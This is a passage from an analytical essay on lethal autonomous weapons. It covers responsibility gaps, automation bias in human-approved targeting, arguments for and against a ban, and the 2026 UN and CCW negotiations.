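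Matthias reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that nobody fully controls a robot that learns. Marino and Tamburrini accept that learning makes robots hard to predict. A machine may do well on its training and test examples but badly on new ones. Even where theory guarantees that serious errors will be rare, it does not limit how severe they can be. This matters for Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels too, since a weapon with a low error rate might still strike a crowded wedding.

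But Marino and Tamburrini deny that responsibility always requires control. The law sometimes makes parents pay for damage their children cause, and producers for damage their goods cause, even when there is no clear causal chain and no one is to blame. One principle behind these rules is that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its burdens. Lawmakers then have to decide which kinds of damage society can tolerate and who should compensate the victims.

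A state could adopt a rule like this for its weapons and pay the families of people its robots wrongly kill. The rule would be worth having, but it would not answer Sparrow, because Marino and Tamburrini limit the gap to moral responsibility and then address it with another kind of responsibility. A father can pay for a window his son broke without being guilty of vandalism. Similarly, a state can pay for a massacre without establishing who is to blame for the killings.

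Sparrow later proposed a stricter rule for armies that do use truly autonomous weapons. The commander would have "strict liability" for any resulting deaths, whether or not the commander was at fault. He admitted that this could be unfair to officers who could not have foreseen what happened. It would be less unfair if a senior officer agreed in advance to answer for the weapon. Even so, there is a strong case for making the state pay and reserving criminal punishment for people who did something wrong.

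### Three levels of robot morality

Tzafestas' own account of robot morality contains a gap that he does not point out. In the 2018 article, he distinguishes three levels:

- Operational morality: moral responsibility lies entirely with the robot's designer and user.
- Functional morality: the robot makes moral judgments without instructions from people, and its designers can no longer predict what it will do. Tzafestas names nobody as responsible.
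- Full morality: the robot is intelligent enough to choose its actions fully autonomously, and is fully responsible for them.

The aircraft in Sparrow's example belongs at the functional level, where Tzafestas does not say who is responsible. Sparrow would also reject the definition of full morality, since he does not think intelligence is enough to make a machine responsible.

The levels don't fit current weapons well. Software that learns to recognize tanks from photographs may surprise its designers, which makes it too unpredictable for the operational level as people usually imagine it. But it is also too simple for the functional level, because it makes no moral judgments.

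Earlier in the same article, Tzafestas quotes a much simpler rule, which he attributes to Roger K. Moore: "Whoever owns and operates a robot is responsible for what he does". (The words may not be Moore's, because the web page Tzafestas cites for them appears to belong to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.) According to this view, the real problem is that some people want to pretend robots are responsible for themselves.

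At the operational level, the rule matches Tzafestas' view of users but leaves out designers. At the functional level, it gives an answer where he gives none. It conflicts with his view only at the full level, where he holds the robot responsible. The two are compatible if the rule covers robots as they are now and full morality describes machines that may never exist. *Roboethics* supports this reading, because Tzafestas writes there that robots are at most partially autonomous, and that a robot does not become an independent agent just because its designers cannot foresee the results. The rule still does not fully settle who is responsible in an army, where the state owns the robot, a soldier operates it and a commander decides where it goes.

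### When a human approves the target

People can be responsible for harm without feeling responsible for it. The war chapter's references include a paper on this danger, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), by Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cummings argued that software which recommends decisions can create a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. They may come to see the computer as in charge and themselves as merely following its advice.

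Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. In one experiment that Cummings describes, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated advice even though they could have checked it against other information. In another study, the answers of 29 computer science students suggested that they held the computer at least partly responsible for computer errors. Design can make these problems worse. Cummings criticizes a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She also points out that the operators of the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

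The evidence for automation bias is stronger than the evidence for a moral buffer, which Cummings presents as a possibility. She thinks physical distance contributes to a moral buffer, but Sparrow doubts that remote control adds much. He says drone operators usually see what happens to their targets, so they may be more reluctant to kill than bomber crews. Cummings also reports that people in a flight simulator who had to justify their decisions made fewer automation bias errors and performed better overall.

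Sparrow noticed that his problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. He asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe is responsible when the label is wrong. Armies now face this question. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts.

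If the officers' figures are right, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of them would be wrong. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a system that had misidentified high school students as potential militants. The officer said the only evidence in their files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which turned out to be an exam list. Anyone who opened and read the spreadsheet could have seen the mistake, but would probably have needed more than 20 seconds.

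A person approves each target in these systems, so none of them is an autonomous weapon. They also leave no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, but the blame may fall on the wrong person. The officer who approves a name is the "controller/supervisor" on Tzafestas' list and the easiest person to accuse, but may have had neither the time nor the information to refuse. Commanders decide in advance, with time to think, how many names an officer must review in an hour and what error rate is acceptable, so they should answer for the deaths that predictably follow.

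## Should autonomous weapons be banned?

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to make fighting more lawful, while the opponents Tzafestas describes would accept only a complete ban. He ends the war section of his 2018 article with recommendations from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which he says are meant "to minimize the development and use" of lethal autonomous robots.

In fact Human Rights Watch wanted a ban. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, it asked all states to:

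- prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons in a binding treaty
- adopt national laws and policies to the same effect
- review technologies that could lead to such weapons, from the very start of their development

Human Rights Watch asked roboticists and others who develop robotic weapons for a professional code of conduct, a milder measure than a ban, to ensure they consider legal and ethical concerns at every stage. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervises it too loosely to matter, so the ban could cover some weapons with a human on the loop.

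Sharkey called for a narrower prohibition in the same year, in the article where he separates the two proportionality problems. He wanted to ban lethal targeting by robots that roam freely. He had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow, Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann.

Tzafestas does not say whether he supports a ban. In the 2018 article, he lists "What types of robots, if any, should not be designed?" among the questions of roboethics, but he never answers it for weapons. He gives three objections to autonomous weapons and no replies, which suggests he sympathizes with the opponents. Yet he also asks the designers of any autonomous weapon to respect proportionality, which would be odd if he thought nobody should build one. He may want strict limits without a ban, which would fit his mild summary of Human Rights Watch, but this is a guess.

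All three of his objections appear among Anderson and Waxman's four:

| Anderson and Waxman's objection | Place in Tzafestas' war chapter and 2018 article |
|---|---|
| No program will ever satisfy the laws of war | First objection |
| Removing the human is wrong in itself | Second objection |
| Nobody can be held accountable | Not on his list, but "responsibility" is one of his four headings |
| Lower risk makes war easier to start | Third objection |

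The last item is worded very similarly in both texts, which say that protecting soldiers and civilians diminishes the "disincentive" to go to war. Tzafestas seems to have followed the other text's list and left out the item he had already discussed under its own heading.

### Is it wrong in itself to remove the human?

Tzafestas states this objection in one sentence and gives no reason for it. In Anderson and Waxman's version, the reason is that a machine cannot replace a person who has a conscience and can make moral judgments. Sparrow offered a fuller reason in *Robots and Respect* (2016), nine years after his argument about responsibility.

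Sparrow builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that even in war we must treat our enemies as persons. On Nagel's view, an attack must be a response to something about the person attacked. A soldier who shoots a rifleman can justify it by pointing to the rifle, but he would have no such justification to offer the rifleman's children if he killed them to demoralize their father. Sparrow infers that there must be at least a minimal relationship between the person who decides to kill and the person who dies. If a robot selects the target, it seems that nobody has made a decision about the person killed, and the robot can't take the place of a human decision-maker because it is not a person and has no relationships with anyone.

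If Sparrow is right, an attack by an autonomous weapon can wrong an enemy soldier even if it is lawful. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because it isn't about mistakes. But in the same paper, he argues that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics have usually admitted, at least in some restricted settings.

The best reply is that armies already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Suppose an artillery officer shells a wood that holds an enemy platoon of 30 soldiers, without seeing them or making a decision about any one of them. Then suppose the officer instead sends in a drone that attacks only soldiers, and only in that wood, for the next ten minutes. In both cases a person has judged that the soldiers in the wood may be attacked, and which of them die depends on physics or software. If shelling them is respectful enough, it is hard to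 see why sending the drone is not.

I think this reply succeeds for the ten-minute drone but not for every autonomous weapon.

If the drone searches a province for a month, it may kill someone who was not a soldier when the officer launched it, in a place the officer never thought about. The officer's judgment then has very little to do with that person. So the argument from respect, like the problem of proportionality, supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search for people to attack. It does not support banning a weapon that only shoots down missiles.

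Sparrow also accepts that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, so public revulsion at killer robots is relevant to his case. This reliance on convention also makes his case less secure, because the revulsion may fade, as Simpson and Müller expect.

Anderson and Waxman reply that the objection rests on a moral principle that people either accept or don't, and that it leaves unclear when a weapon becomes too autonomous. The second point is a difficulty for anyone drafting a treaty. Their infantry robot moves from human control to near-independence in small steps, and the principle alone doesn't determine which step is wrong.

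### Would robots make war more likely?

The last objection is about *jus ad bellum*, the decision to go to war. If a country replaces soldiers with robots, fewer of its soldiers die, and its leaders have less reason to avoid a war. Tzafestas adds that more accurate robots would also harm fewer civilians, which removes another reason to avoid one.

Anderson and Waxman reply that this argument would count against any technology that protects soldiers or civilians. Body armor, field hospitals and precise bombs all make war less deadly, and few people want to abolish them. There is also something ugly about keeping soldiers and civilians in danger so that their leaders will hesitate to go to war.

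The reply shows that the objection is not unique to autonomous weapons, but not that the effect is absent or small. The reply is weaker against a version that Human Rights Watch raised in 2012, in which robots shift the burden of war from soldiers to civilians. Suppose that without robots, ten wars in a decade would each kill 500 soldiers and 500 civilians. With robots, each war kills 100 soldiers but still kills 500 civilians, and leaders start 12 wars instead of ten. Total deaths fall from 10,000 to 7,200, but civilian deaths rise from 5,000 to 6,000. If robots also reduced civilian deaths to 400 per war, the 12 wars would kill 4,800 civilians, slightly fewer than without robots.

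Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how many more wars there would be, how much safer civilians would be in each, and whether the extra wars would be just. Nobody knows the first two. Remote-controlled robots also keep soldiers out of danger, so the objection is a weak reason to single out autonomous ones. The best reason to do so is scale. An army can run out of pilots if each drone needs one, but the number of autonomous drones it can use is limited mainly by how many it can buy.

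### The case against a ban

Anderson and Waxman (2013) think a ban would be unworkable and possibly harmful. Weapons become autonomous in small steps, so a treaty would have to draw a line between weapons that are very similar. States that see a military advantage would be tempted to stay out or cheat. Inspectors would struggle to detect cheating, because a drone that waits for approval and one that does not may differ only in software. A ban might also lead to more deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer deadly mistakes than soldiers.

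Anderson and Waxman would rather have standards grow gradually out of existing law. The United States would review whether each new weapon can meet the requirements of discrimination and proportionality, publish the principles it uses, and try to persuade allies and others to adopt them. They admit that this would require the US military to resist its habit of secrecy. They expect such standards to adapt to new technology more easily than a treaty could.

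The point about inspection is their strongest, but it also weakens their own proposal, because if outsiders can't tell whether a drone waits for approval, they can't tell whether a state follows its published standards either. The worry about cheating is less decisive, since a treaty can restrain the states that join and put pressure on the rest. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons were in wide use. But armies could give up blinding lasers more easily than autonomy, which lets a drone keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

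### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they also agreed the laser ban. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The talks began in 2014 and later moved to a group of government experts. In 2023 the members asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

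The GGE on LAWS spent much of its time defining autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, provisionally described one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

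By then, 76 states supported such negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were members of the CCW, or about 55 percent of its membership. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW decides by consensus.

The members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a report sharply critical of the outcome, traced how the proposal shrank:

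1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the text was about a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. Overnight, the protocol became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
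5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both were gone, and the remaining task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the result. In a Reuters story published by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing" but added that it could have been much worse.

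The diplomat's verdict seems about right. The experts may now draft an instrument instead of just its "elements", which is some progress after three years. But Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028, and neither has promised anything.

### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty do much better in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 3 against and 15 abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

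These numbers overstate the support for a ban. In the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly only called on CCW members to work toward completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A state can vote for that without wanting to prohibit anything. The count that Stop Killer Robots made during the November conference is a better guide. According to JURIST, the group found that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

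Those states could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did with landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s. Løvold thinks they now have to. No state could veto such a treaty, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not sign it, which is roughly what Anderson and Waxman predicted.

### What the military powers want

At the November conference, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Israel also opposed binding rules. India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they start. Few armies would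 want such a weapon, so the proposal is further from a ban than it sounds.

The United States has had its own rules since November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 two days after Human Rights Watch published its report. The directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a human to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

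This is close to what Anderson and Waxman recommended, and the American preference for voluntary norms fits their proposal. But their plan also needs the United States to build common standards with others, which it has recently been less willing to do. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in November 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing two General Assembly resolutions that called for more scrutiny of military AI.

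The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by a supplier. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

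### What has changed since Tzafestas wrote

Tzafestas described opponents of lethal autonomous robots who wanted to prohibit them entirely, but the most prominent proposals now would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others only against objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but presumably not a bridge that an army is using. This proposal fits the argument from respect fairly well, since that argument applies only to attacks on people. It would also leave defenses such as Phalanx largely unaffected, which avoids one of the easier objections to a total ban.

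His statement that a human still makes the firing decision is also less accurate now, though it is hard to say by how much. Deen (2026) writes in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are increasingly being deployed in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. But when the UN and the ICRC appealed for new rules in August 2026, they had not confirmed any use on the battlefield, according to the news story in ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Use is hard to confirm partly because a drone that chooses its own target looks much like one that flies itself to a target a pilot has chosen, and outsiders who see only the explosion can't tell which it was.

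The objections have hardly changed. In the August appeal, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", restating the objection that removing the human is wrong in itself. They also warned against weapons that "make it easier to wage war", as quoted by Common Dreams. The 2025 resolution likewise lists "lowering the threshold" for conflicts among its concerns. Anderson and Waxman's reply to that worry is as good as it was in 2013, and there is still no estimate of how many extra wars easier fighting would cause.
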